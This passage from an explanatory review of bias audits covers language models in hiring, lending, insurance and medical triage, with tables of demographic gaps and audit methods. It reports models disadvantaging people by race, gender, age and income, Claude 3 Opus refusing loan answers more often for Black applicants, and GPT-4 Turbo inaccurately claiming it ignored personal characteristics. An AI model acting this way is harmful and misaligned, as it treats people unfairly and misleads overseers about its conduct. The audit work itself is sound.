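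Most models chose women slightly more often for the welcome outcomes. Removing the stated gender but keeping the names reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. For the unwelcome outcomes, the models chose men and women about equally often. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that models tend to pick a woman's name whatever the question.

The results for ethnicity were weaker. Most models showed no significant difference between ethnic groups in welcome outcomes. Across all the models' decisions combined, there was a significant but extremely small difference, which disappeared when Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left only the names.

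The order of the candidates had a marked effect. For welcome outcomes, most models tended to choose whoever came first in the prompt. If a model picks the first candidate 60 per cent of the time regardless of gender, and the auditor always lists the woman first, the model will choose women 60 per cent of the time and men 40 per cent. The auditor will then find a 20-point gap that has nothing to do with gender. Auditors who compare candidates in pairs therefore have to present each pair in both orders.

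Rozado had already asked models to compare CVs directly in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026). The models chose CVs with women's names more often across a range of professions, but came closer to equal treatment when they judged each CV separately. A forced choice can make a slight preference more visible. If two candidates are almost equally good, a model may give both an interview when it answers yes or no for each, but it has to reject one when it compares them.

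### An average of zero across 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) examined three stages of a job search: writing a résumé, recommending a salary and screening candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers chose the job seeker's gender at random. Elass (2024) preregistered a plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, in which the prompt identifies the person as a woman, identifies them as a man, or omits gender.

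The Russian news report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Most are larger and newer than the models in the earlier hiring audits.

According to El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos*, the résumés differed by gender before anyone scored them. Those for women had 31.1 per cent more terms about language skills than those for men, 10 per cent more about an agreeable personality and 6.5 per cent more about tasks that do not lead to promotion. They had 5.1 per cent fewer terms associated with ambitious jobs. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 per cent of the time.

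A separate study in *Nature* found a similar problem with age. Forbes India's *AI and online images are reflecting flawed views of working women* reports that Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations. ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and when asked to evaluate the résumés, it gave older men the highest ratings.

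*Automating inequality?* found almost no average difference between men's and women's scores at the screening stage across all occupations. In occupations dominated by one sex, however, the models favoured that sex. Women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men where they held fewer than 10 per cent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they held more than 80 per cent.

A small difference in scores can have a larger effect on who gets shortlisted. Suppose men average 75 points with a standard deviation of 15, women average 2 points less, and the cut-off is 75. Half the men and about 45 per cent of the women would pass. In the study's simulation of shortlisting, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass in the most male-dominated occupations.

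These results combine the effects of stated gender and wording, because the models had written different résumés for men and women. To separate the two, the researchers also changed the stated gender on the same résumé, as in an ordinary correspondence audit. Antipov reports that models could still score the same résumé differently, so both the stated gender and the wording contributed to the gaps.

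When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models also recommended salaries that were on average 1.6 per cent lower for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the prompt gave a name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large real pay gaps, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the study, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School warns that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He recommends auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time. He also notes that telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent.

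Estimating the gap in each occupation takes far more data than estimating a single average. If an auditor needs 1,140 pairs to detect a 2-point gap overall, detecting the same gap in each of 98 occupations would take about 112,000 pairs, before any correction for multiple tests. Grouping occupations by their share of women, as the study did, takes far fewer pairs, provided the auditor fixes the groups in advance.

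### Where the results conflict

Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier gender studies contradicted one another because gaps run in opposite directions in different occupations. The choice of jobs can change which gender an audit finds favoured. Suppose a model favours women by 5 points in female-dominated jobs and men by 5 points in male-dominated ones. An audit with 60 per cent of its jobs in the first group would show a 1-point advantage for women, and one with the opposite mix would show the same advantage for men.

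This could explain part of the advantage for women that Gaebler and colleagues found, since two-thirds of the applicants for the teaching jobs they studied were women. It could also affect Gao and colleagues' results. They searched for entry-level jobs with words such as "assistant", "coordinator" and "analyst", and they report only the average gender gap across those jobs. But *Automating inequality?* tested only gender, so its results cannot explain the disagreements about race.

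Those disagreements are clearest for GPT-3.5, which four of the audits tested. It favoured white and male names in Gao and colleagues' test and slightly favoured white names in one of Armstrong and colleagues' three tests. In An and colleagues' emails, it accepted women about 2.3 points more often than men and treated Black and white applicants almost equally. In Gaebler and colleagues' audit, it rated women and minority candidates higher.

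All four teams tested GPT-3.5, though possibly different versions, so the model's age cannot explain these differences. The tasks were very different. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word decision on a short profile, while Gaebler and colleagues supplied a long application, changed several signs of identity at once and asked for a written assessment before the rating. Since the same model can favour different groups in different tests, the change that Gao and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024 may not hold for other hiring tasks.

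Audits can also find gaps in the same direction but of different sizes. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured Black candidates by about 3 points in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring test, but by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. Arcuschin and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning. They also searched for biases among many attributes, and such a search tends to pick out overestimates.

Audits disagree on whether models favour men or women when choosing between them. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi ran more than 40 million simulations using 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website, eWeek reports. Most of the models recommended equally qualified men more often than women, especially for better-paid jobs. Rozado, by contrast, found a slight preference for women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested mid-sized open models on Indian advertisements,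 so the models, the country and the mix of jobs could all have contributed to the difference.

A model that favours women for interviews may still recommend lower pay for them. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), changing the stated gender from female to male raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408. Men also received higher recommendations when only a name signalled gender, although the size of the gap varied between models. Pay differs between men and women in the real labour market, so a model may reproduce that difference in its salary recommendations even if it screens men and women equally.

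Some systems may disadvantage both groups in a comparison. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that some penalised candidates merely because their résumés contained demographic signals. If the penalty is the same for every group, comparing two groups won't reveal it, so an audit also needs a version of the application without the signals.

The table summarises the main audits. Gaps in points are percentage points unless the table says otherwise.

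| Study | Models | Cue | Size of test | Direction and size of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 32 full names | 48,000 scores | White names 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on a 100-point scale, with one of three prompts |
| An and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | 300 first names | 2.3 million emails | Highest and lowest groups 1.6 to 3.8 points apart; Hispanic men lowest in three models |
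| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 | Names, pronouns and other signs | 6,408 applications per model | Women and most minority groups rated moderately higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Fourteen, from 2023 to 2026 | Full names | 24,024 race pairs and 48,048 gender pairs per model | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9; later models near zero, or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 and women by up to 5.8 |
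| Rozado | Several | Stated gender or ethnicity, with names | Pairs of candidates, repeated with genders swapped | Women chosen slightly more often for welcome outcomes; little or no difference by ethnicity |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Mid-sized open models | Applicant's gender | More than 40 million simulations | Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs |
| *Automating inequality?* | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Stated gender, with names as a check | 35,280 generated résumés | Average near zero; women scored 2.7% lower in the most male-dominated jobs and about as much higher in the most female-dominated |
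| *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* | Several, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stated gender, then names | 6,000 queries, then 20,000 per model | Recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men when the prompt stated gender |

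## What have audits found in lending and other approvals?

Audits of lending have produced conflicting evidence about which applicants models favour. In a 2024 experiment with mortgage applications, five of eight leading models approved Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. But an earlier test covering 70 kinds of decision, including loans, found that a model favoured Black people. Newer lending audits have also had mixed results.

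### Seventy decisions in one test

Tamkin and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested the company's Claude 2 on many possible uses of a language model, including some that nobody had yet built. They wrote 70 scenarios with the help of a language model. Each scenario ends in a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole, award a scholarship or issue a visa, and yes is the good outcome for that person.

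Each scenario has blanks for the person's age, gender and race. The researchers filled them with nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial groups. That makes 135 combinations for each scenario and 9,450 prompts in all. In a second version, they still stated the age but used a name to signal race and gender.

The prompts are short descriptions with much less detail than a real loan file. Anthropic published them, so other researchers could test other models with the same questions.

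### How the discrimination score works

Tamkin and colleagues calculated the probability of approval from the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, rather than from a count of its answers. They divided the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two. If the model gives "yes" 60 per cent and "no" 20 per cent, with the rest going to other words, the probability of approval is 60 / 80, or 75 per cent.

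They then converted each probability *p* to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, and 75 per cent has log odds of about 1.1. A shift of one percentage point changes the log odds more near 0 or 100 per cent than near 50 per cent.

Finally, they fitted a regression that estimates how much age, gender and race each change the log odds of approval. It includes an effect for each scenario, because a model may approve nearly every refund and hardly any parole requests. Suppose that in one scenario the model gives a white man an 80 per cent chance of approval and a Black man of the same age 85 per cent, and that in a harder scenario it gives them 30 and 38 per cent. The log odds differ by about 0.35 in both scenarios, so the effect of race is about the same despite the very different approval rates.

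The discrimination score is the estimated difference in log odds of approval compared with a 60-year-old white man, whose score is zero by definition. A score of +1.0 raises a 10 per cent chance of approval to 23 per cent, a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to 96 per cent. The number of decisions a given score would change therefore depends on the starting probability.

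### Claude 2 and the instructions that reduced its scores

Claude 2 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It disfavoured people older than 60. The racial effects were weaker when only a name signalled the person's race.

Tamkin and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts. They told the model that discrimination was illegal, told it to ignore demographic information, or asked it to reason about how to avoid bias. The best instructions reduced the score to about 0.15, enough to move a 50 per cent chance to just under 54 per cent.

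A low score alone does not show that an instruction works well, because a model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would score zero and be useless. The researchers therefore checked how closely the new decisions followed the original ones. With the best instructions, the correlation was about 92 per cent, so the model was still distinguishing strong cases from weak ones. Some departure from the original decisions is desirable, since those contained the bias.

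### Later models on the same questions

In a project with the Dutch agency for employment and social security, Huijzer and Chen (2025) adapted the 70 scenarios for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in *Discrimination by LLMs*. They removed American references, translated the texts into Dutch, and used backgrounds relevant to the Netherlands, such as Turkish and Moroccan, alongside American ones. They combined the scenarios with three ages, two genders, six backgrounds, both kinds of cue, two languages and several instructions to produce 151,200 prompts.

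Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans, as Claude 2 had. For GPT-4o in English, stating an African-American background raised the log odds of a yes by 0.33 compared with a European-American one, and names alone raised them by 0.16. In a typical scenario, stating this background would raise a 65-year-old man's chance of a yes from about 88 to 91 per cent. But GPT-3.5 gave lower probabilities to people with a stated Turkish background than to European Americans in both languages.

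Instructions helped less than they had with Claude 2. The most effective one reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by an average of 27 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues used a different measure, an average score, but the result still suggests that an instruction tested on one model may be much less effective on another.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models the questions. The scores they report include +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for people aged 100, much the same pattern as before. But they could not distinguish these effects from those of paraphrasing the prompts.

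This is a serious objection to reading a large score as proof of bias, but it does not show that the models treat groups equally. Comparing the size of the changes could miss a small preference that always favors the same group, and Yang and colleagues recommend regression for detecting an effect's direction.

The models in both re-runs date from 2024 or earlier, so they say little about the models that companies use now.

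### A mortgage underwriting experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used 1,000 American mortgage applications from 2022, which lenders had disclosed under federal law. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers gave each application three: 640 (fair), 715 (good) and 790 (very good). They paired each score once with the line "Race: Black" and once with "Race: White", which made 6,000 prompts. The model had to approve or deny each loan and choose an interest rate from 3 to 10 per cent, in half-point steps.

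Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. It approved about 96 per cent of white applicants, so the gap means it rejected Black applicants about three times as often. When the researchers asked it whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, its reply was that it did not take personal characteristics into account.

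They put the same applications to seven other models in April 2024.

| Model | Approved, white | Approved, Black | Gap in points | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 | 47 basis points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 9.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 | 37 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 1.1 | 19 |
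| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.3 (not significant) | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | −0.3 (not significant) | 9 |

Larger or newer models were not reliably fairer. Claude 3 Opus had a much bigger approval gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT-4 Turbo had a bigger gap than the older GPT-4.

The table also understates the problem with Opus, which often refused to answer when the applicant was Black. Even after up to ten attempts, it gave a usable answer for only 74 per cent of those applications, compared with nearly 100 per cent for white applicants. If a lender treated a refusal as a rejection, about 84 per cent of white applicants and 55 per cent of Black applicants would get approval, a gap of 29 percentage points.

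Bowen and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo without stating the applicant's race, to see whether the gap came from favouring white applicants or disfavouring Black ones. Adding "White" raised approvals by 0.8 points, while adding "Black" lowered them by 7.7 and "Hispanic" by 1.2, so most of the gap between white and Black applicants came from disfavouring Black applicants. The model also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and quoted them interest rates 17 basis points higher. It showed no significant difference by gender.

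These results conflict with those from the 70 scenarios, where GPT-3.5 favoured African Americans. The scenarios are prose with arguments on both sides, and only 11 of them concern finance, so an average over all 70 could hide a penalty for African Americans in lending. The mortgage prompt is closer to a form, with race listed beside income and debt as though it were another input. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

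### Why approvals are not enough

Lenders decide both whether to lend and what interest rate to charge, so an audit that records only approvals can miss unequal treatment. Llama 3 8B approved every application but recommended a higher average interest rate for Black applicants.

Interest rates are also a more sensitive measure than approvals, because a model that approves nearly everyone produces few discordant pairs but can still raise one applicant's rate by half a percentage point. If every change were a single half-point increase, GPT-4 Turbo's average gap of 35 basis points would mean that it raised the rate for about 70 per cent of Black applicants.

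Small differences in interest rates add up over a mortgage. Bowen and colleagues estimate that, on a $334,000 loan over 30 years, an applicant with a credit score of 654 would get a rate of 5.41 per cent if white and 5.88 per cent if Black. The Black applicant would pay about $99 more a month, or about $35,700 over the life of the loan.

Among human lenders, too, gaps in approvals and prices can differ. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found gaps in access to mortgages between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even within the same bank and loan officer, but almost no gaps in cost. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. A lender that reported only its approval rates would therefore miss the increase in the cost gap.

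### Applicants near the cut-off

The racial gap was largest for applicants with weaker finances. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13.3 points at a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, and 3.7 points at 776, one standard deviation above. The gap also grew as the applicant's debts increased relative to income and as the loan increased relative to the home's value.

Much of this pattern arises because the model approves almost everyone with a high score, which leaves little room for a gap. In log odds, calculated from the published averages, the gap is roughly 1.3 at the lower score and 1.0 at the higher one, a far smaller change than from 13.3 percentage points to 3.7. But interest rates have no such ceiling, and their gap was also larger at the lower score, at 47 basis points compared with 24. Whatever the cause, the lost approvals are mainly among people who already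 have the most trouble borrowing.

The racial gap in approvals is safer to quote in percentage points than as an equivalent change in credit score, because scores affected Black applicants much more than white ones. Bowen and colleagues say that being Black had about the same effect on approval as a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score. They get this figure by dividing the racial gap by the average effect of a credit score. Using the effect for white applicants alone, the equivalent drop would be about 270 points, far beyond the 150-point range they tested.

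### Names and addresses that stand in for race

Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, which American law forbids them to use in a credit decision, but the model may see a name or an address. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the race line with names that more than 80 per cent of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and recommended interest rates 10 basis points higher. These gaps were 15 and 29 per cent as large as those found when the application stated the applicant's race.

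In another test, they gave each applicant a city. For every state, they chose the two cities of more than 50,000 people with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents. In Georgia, these were Stonecrest, where 92 per cent of residents are Black, and Alpharetta, where 10 per cent are. The model recommended interest rates 6 basis points higher for applicants from the cities with more Black residents, but its approval rates did not differ significantly. In twelve states, the two cities' shares differed by less than 5 percentage points, so the average probably understates the rate gap where cities are more segregated.

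A city is harder to interpret as a cue than a name. Cities differ in incomes and housing markets as well as racial composition, so a model could respond to those differences without inferring anyone's race. The lender can't delete the address, because it needs to know which property secures the loan. An auditor can narrow the possible explanations by comparing places with similar house prices and incomes but different racial compositions.

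### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues repeated the main test with one extra sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 to 14 basis points. White applicants' rates also fell, by 11 basis points.

An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the rate gap. An auditor who checked only approvals would have called the first instruction a complete success and missed the remaining rate gap of 14 basis points, which would cost a Black borrower roughly $10,000 over 30 years on the $334,000 loan.

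The researchers tested these instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with race stated outright. Karvonen and Marks later found that similar instructions could fail in more realistic hiring prompts.

### Could differences in risk explain the gap?

Race may be correlated with the chance that a borrower falls behind on payments, and a model could have learned that correlation. This would change the explanation for the gap, but it would not make the model's use of race lawful. Bowen and colleagues examined 1,000 loans that lenders had approved in 2022, along with the borrowers' true credit scores and later payment records.

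GPT-4 Turbo's suggested loan rates showed a clear racial penalty only when the researchers disclosed borrowers' race. Without that information, its rates were 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 5.5 basis points after adjusting for credit scores, debts and loan size. When the researchers disclosed the borrowers' true race, the gap was 68 basis points, and 43 remained after the same adjustment.

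Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in late payments, and Bowen and colleagues conclude that the penalty was unlikely to maximise profits. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the data are also consistent with a substantial difference in risk. About 10 per cent of borrowers fell behind, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the racial difference runs from about 7 percentage points lower to 9 points higher for Black borrowers.

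Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) studied human lenders in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Using confidential records, they found that observable risk explained most of the racial disparity in denials. A difference of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of it. GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3-point gap with names is about the same size, while its 8.5-point gap with a stated label is far larger. However, an experiment on identical applications and a statistical adjustment of real ones measure slightly different things.

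### Lending audits since 2025

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also stated each applicant's race, but used simulated mortgage applicants and openly available models at temperature 0. It reports the average racial difference in interest rates and how often the rate differed at all. Like a flip rate, this frequency can count as evidence of bias only if it is compared with a control.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used names to signal race in 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. It concludes that a model's decisions can look fair while its internal workings are biased. The applications covered 20 bands of credit score, so an even split would put only 75 pairs in each band. If the share of discordant pairs were the same as in the GPT-3.5 hiring audit, 75 pairs could reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points or more, while all 1,500 could detect a gap of about 1.7 points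 or more.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gap between names in lending either. In Rozado's paired choices, which included loan approvals, most models showed no significant ethnic difference. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans for members of minority religions.

It is not yet known whether newer models still penalise Black borrowers. Two 2026 audits found no clear gap between names, but names are a weaker cue than the stated label in the 2024 experiment. In that experiment, names alone moved approvals by only 1.3 points, a gap that a smaller audit could easily miss. Settling the question would require running the 2024 prompts, with both labels and names, on current models.

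Mortgage companies also use models for work before the final decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests tasks such as matching payroll deposits to an employer and flagging large deposits for scrutiny. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 got about 77 per cent of the answers exactly right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 51 per cent. An auditor could test whether the errors fall equally on different groups by changing the name on the bank statements and comparing how often the model flags the same deposit.

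There is even less evidence from insurance. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) describes it as limited, even though models can already process a claim's photographs, vehicle data and written account together. A photograph or written account could still reveal the claimant's identity after an auditor swaps the name.

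## What have audits found in medical triage and treatment?

Clinical audits disagree about which patient groups models treat differently and by how much. A very large audit from 2025 found that labels for race, housing, income and sexual orientation changed the care models recommended. A 2026 audit of emergency triage found that several models gave Black patients higher priority than white patients with the same symptoms. The most detailed audit of pain treatment, from November 2026, found no reliable difference by race or sex but could not rule out moderate gaps in opioid recommendations.

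### The same case with a different patient

A clinical audit keeps the symptoms, vital signs and test results fixed and changes the description of the patient. For example, "a 38-year-old Black woman" might become "a 38-year-old white man". The model judges how urgent the case is, orders tests or chooses a treatment. Many audits use the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale that runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent).

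An auditor can assume that race and sex should make no difference in hiring, but they sometimes should in medicine. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her, and this justifies giving her higher priority than a man with the same pain. Age can matter too, since chest pain is more worrying at 75 than at 25. One of the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote for their pain audit is a sickle cell crisis, and sickle cell disease is much more common among Black people in the United States. Their conclusions stayed the same when they repeated the analysis without that case.

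Auditors differ in how they treat demographic gaps that could be justified. Bellibatlu and colleagues decide in advance which combinations of attribute and decision could justify a difference, and in which direction, and exclude them from any claim of bias. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, assume that triage should not depend on race or sex. They point out that the guidelines for the Emergency Severity Index have no explicit demographic rules, but acknowledge that sex in particular may justify a different decision. A sex gap in their results is therefore a reason to examine the cases before concluding that there is bias.

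It can also be hard to say which answer is better for the patient. Higher priority helps someone who is seriously ill but makes other patients wait longer. A referral for a mental health assessment may be useful, or it may mean that nobody investigates the physical symptoms.

### Social labels on 1,000 emergency cases

The largest of these audits, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 31 different sociodemographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The labels affected the models' recommendations about how urgently to treat a patient, which scans to order and whether to assess the patient's mental health. UCSF CODEX covered the study in *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

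Tzortzatou Nanopoulou recounts in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models were more likely to recommend advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, for patients labelled as high-income.

The income result is the hardest to defend on medical grounds, because a patient's income does not change whether a head injury needs a scan. A doctor may reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital if the patient has nowhere to recover, but homelessness does not justify every difference in tests or treatment.

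With so many cases, the audit could detect fairly small differences. If a fifth of matched pairs were discordant, 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of about 4 percentage points in a single model. Pooling nine models would reduce this to 1.3 points if the pairs were independent, but they are not, because the models judged the same cases. A statistically significant difference could therefore be large or quite small.

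Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three older Chinese models from the Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan families. They used 19 teaching cases whose symptoms have little connection with social background. For each case, they wrote prompts with all 32 combinations of the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. They ran each prompt 25 times on each model, which produced 45,600 responses.

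In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one of these characteristics significantly changed how highly the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely. Sex made a difference in eight cases and ethnicity in seven, but the favoured group varied from case to case. Only insurance had a consistent effect. It made a difference in two cases, and in both the models ranked the experts' diagnosis higher for insured patients.

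The treatment recommendations showed clearer patterns. The models more often referred patients to another hospital who belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or had no insurance, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a possible refusal to treat them. The models also recommended pain medication more often for men. But all 45,600 responses come from the same 19 cases.

### Triage by race and sex

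Lee and colleagues used records of real emergency patients from a public hospital database, excluding patients with mostly missing data. They reported 2,280 prompts, which corresponds to 190 patients, each described once for every combination of two sexes (male and female) and six racial groups. Seven models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index.

The table, calculated from their published averages, shows how much higher a priority each model gave to women than to men, and to Black patients than to white patients, measured in levels on the five-level scale. An asterisk marks a significant effect of sex, or of race across all six groups, after a Bonferroni correction.

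| Model | Women over men | Black over white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.27* | 0.43* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.11* | 0.32* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.16* | 0.31* |
| GPT-4o | −0.05 | 0.10* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | 0.03* |
| o3-mini | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.00 | −0.03 |

A model would produce a gap of 0.43 levels if it moved 43 per cent of patients up one level when they were described as Black. The largest gap between two combinations of race and sex was in GPT-4o mini, where Native Hawaiian women averaged 2.38 and white men 3.05.

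Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex in Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. White men had the lowest priority in only three of the seven models, and in one of those they tied with Asian men. These results do not support the paper's conclusions that every model showed a significant bias and that white men were always the least favoured group.

The published averages for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini are consistent with a calculation over 190 patients, but those for the four models with the largest racial gaps are consistent with only 65, 60, 44 and 42 patients. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. The models may have failed to give usable answers for the other patients. If so, the largest gaps in the audit describe a small and possibly unusual group.

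This also affects their finding that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias. GPT-4o mini's gap between Black and white patients fell from 0.32 to about 0.10 levels with reasoning, but the averages with reasoning are consistent with 129 patients instead of 65, so some of the improvement could come from the change in patients. With reasoning, race still had a significant effect in both GPT-4o models but no longer in the two Claude models.

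Other triage audits from 2026 used different measures. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an earlier study by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed the decisions of five proprietary models in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These rates do not show which gender did better, or whether the changes cancelled out.

Jarrett and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine*, instead used patients' outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful. According to Young and Matthews, the study found harmful changes when the record mentioned homelessness, substance use, a psychiatric history or frequent visits, and when the patient's age changed, but none for race, language or insurance. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reliable gap in their triage test with names. In *Artificial intolerance*, Huang and colleagues found that even a single sentence of stigmatising language in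 a patient's notes made models less likely to recommend aggressive treatment.

### Which audits measured the models' own instability?

Most of these audits did not measure the instability floor, which is needed to interpret a flip rate.

| Audit | Repeated runs of identical prompts |
|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | 100 of the 1,000 cases, five times each |
| Liu and colleagues | Every prompt, 25 times |
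| Lee and colleagues | None reported; temperature 0 |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | No floor reported |
| Young and Matthews, pain audit | Every prompt, three or five times, with a floor for each model |

Omar and colleagues found no significant difference between their repeated runs on any of four questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this shows the overall distribution of answers was stable, but individual decisions could still have changed often. For example, a model that admitted a different random half of the patients in each run would have the same admission rate every time.

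The missing floor matters most for *EQUITRIAGE*, because its flip rates combine the effect of gender with chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured floors of up to 23.7 per cent on other models and decisions, so chance alone could plausibly account for a flip rate of 9.9 per cent. Chance is a less likely explanation for a rate of 43.8 per cent, but only repeated runs of the same model on the same cases could rule it out.

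The floor has less effect on the gaps that Omar et al. and Lee et al. report, because random changes tend to cancel out across many patients.

### Two studies of pain treatment

Pain treatment is a natural place to look for bias because no test measures pain, so clinicians have to judge it from what the patient says and does. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with acute abdominal pain in which 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. They also cite a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and trainee doctors believed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

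*Q-Pain* (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a set of pain cases and found significant gaps in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Later, Cameron Young and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases and found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. They stated the patient's race outright and did not report the smallest gap they could have detected.

Young and Matthews set out to test both demographic labels and names against a measured baseline of random variation. They described each patient as a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and compared the other seven identities with the white man. They ran every configuration at a temperature of 0.7.

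#### Six cases and four small models

The first study used six cases of acute pain, including a broken thigh bone, a migraine and a kidney stone. Four models that a hospital could run on its own computers rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

In their pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the prompts, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers. An audit with those prompts would have found almost perfect equality between demographic groups because the models were not assessing pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved, such as pacing the room or guarding an injured leg.

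With the new prompts, no difference remained significant after correction, whether the prompt stated race and sex or gave only a name. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.12 points. Llama 3.2 3B gave each case the same rating for every patient and in every run, so its result is weak evidence about fairness.

The results for opioids were much less certain. In the largest measured gap, Gemma 3 12B recommended strong opioids 10 percentage points less often for Black women than for white men when the prompt stated race and sex. Because there were only six cases, the margins of error across the study extended to 25 points in one direction and 20 in the other. The study therefore could not rule out a gap of about 20 points, which would be a serious disparity.

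#### Fifty more cases and 17 models

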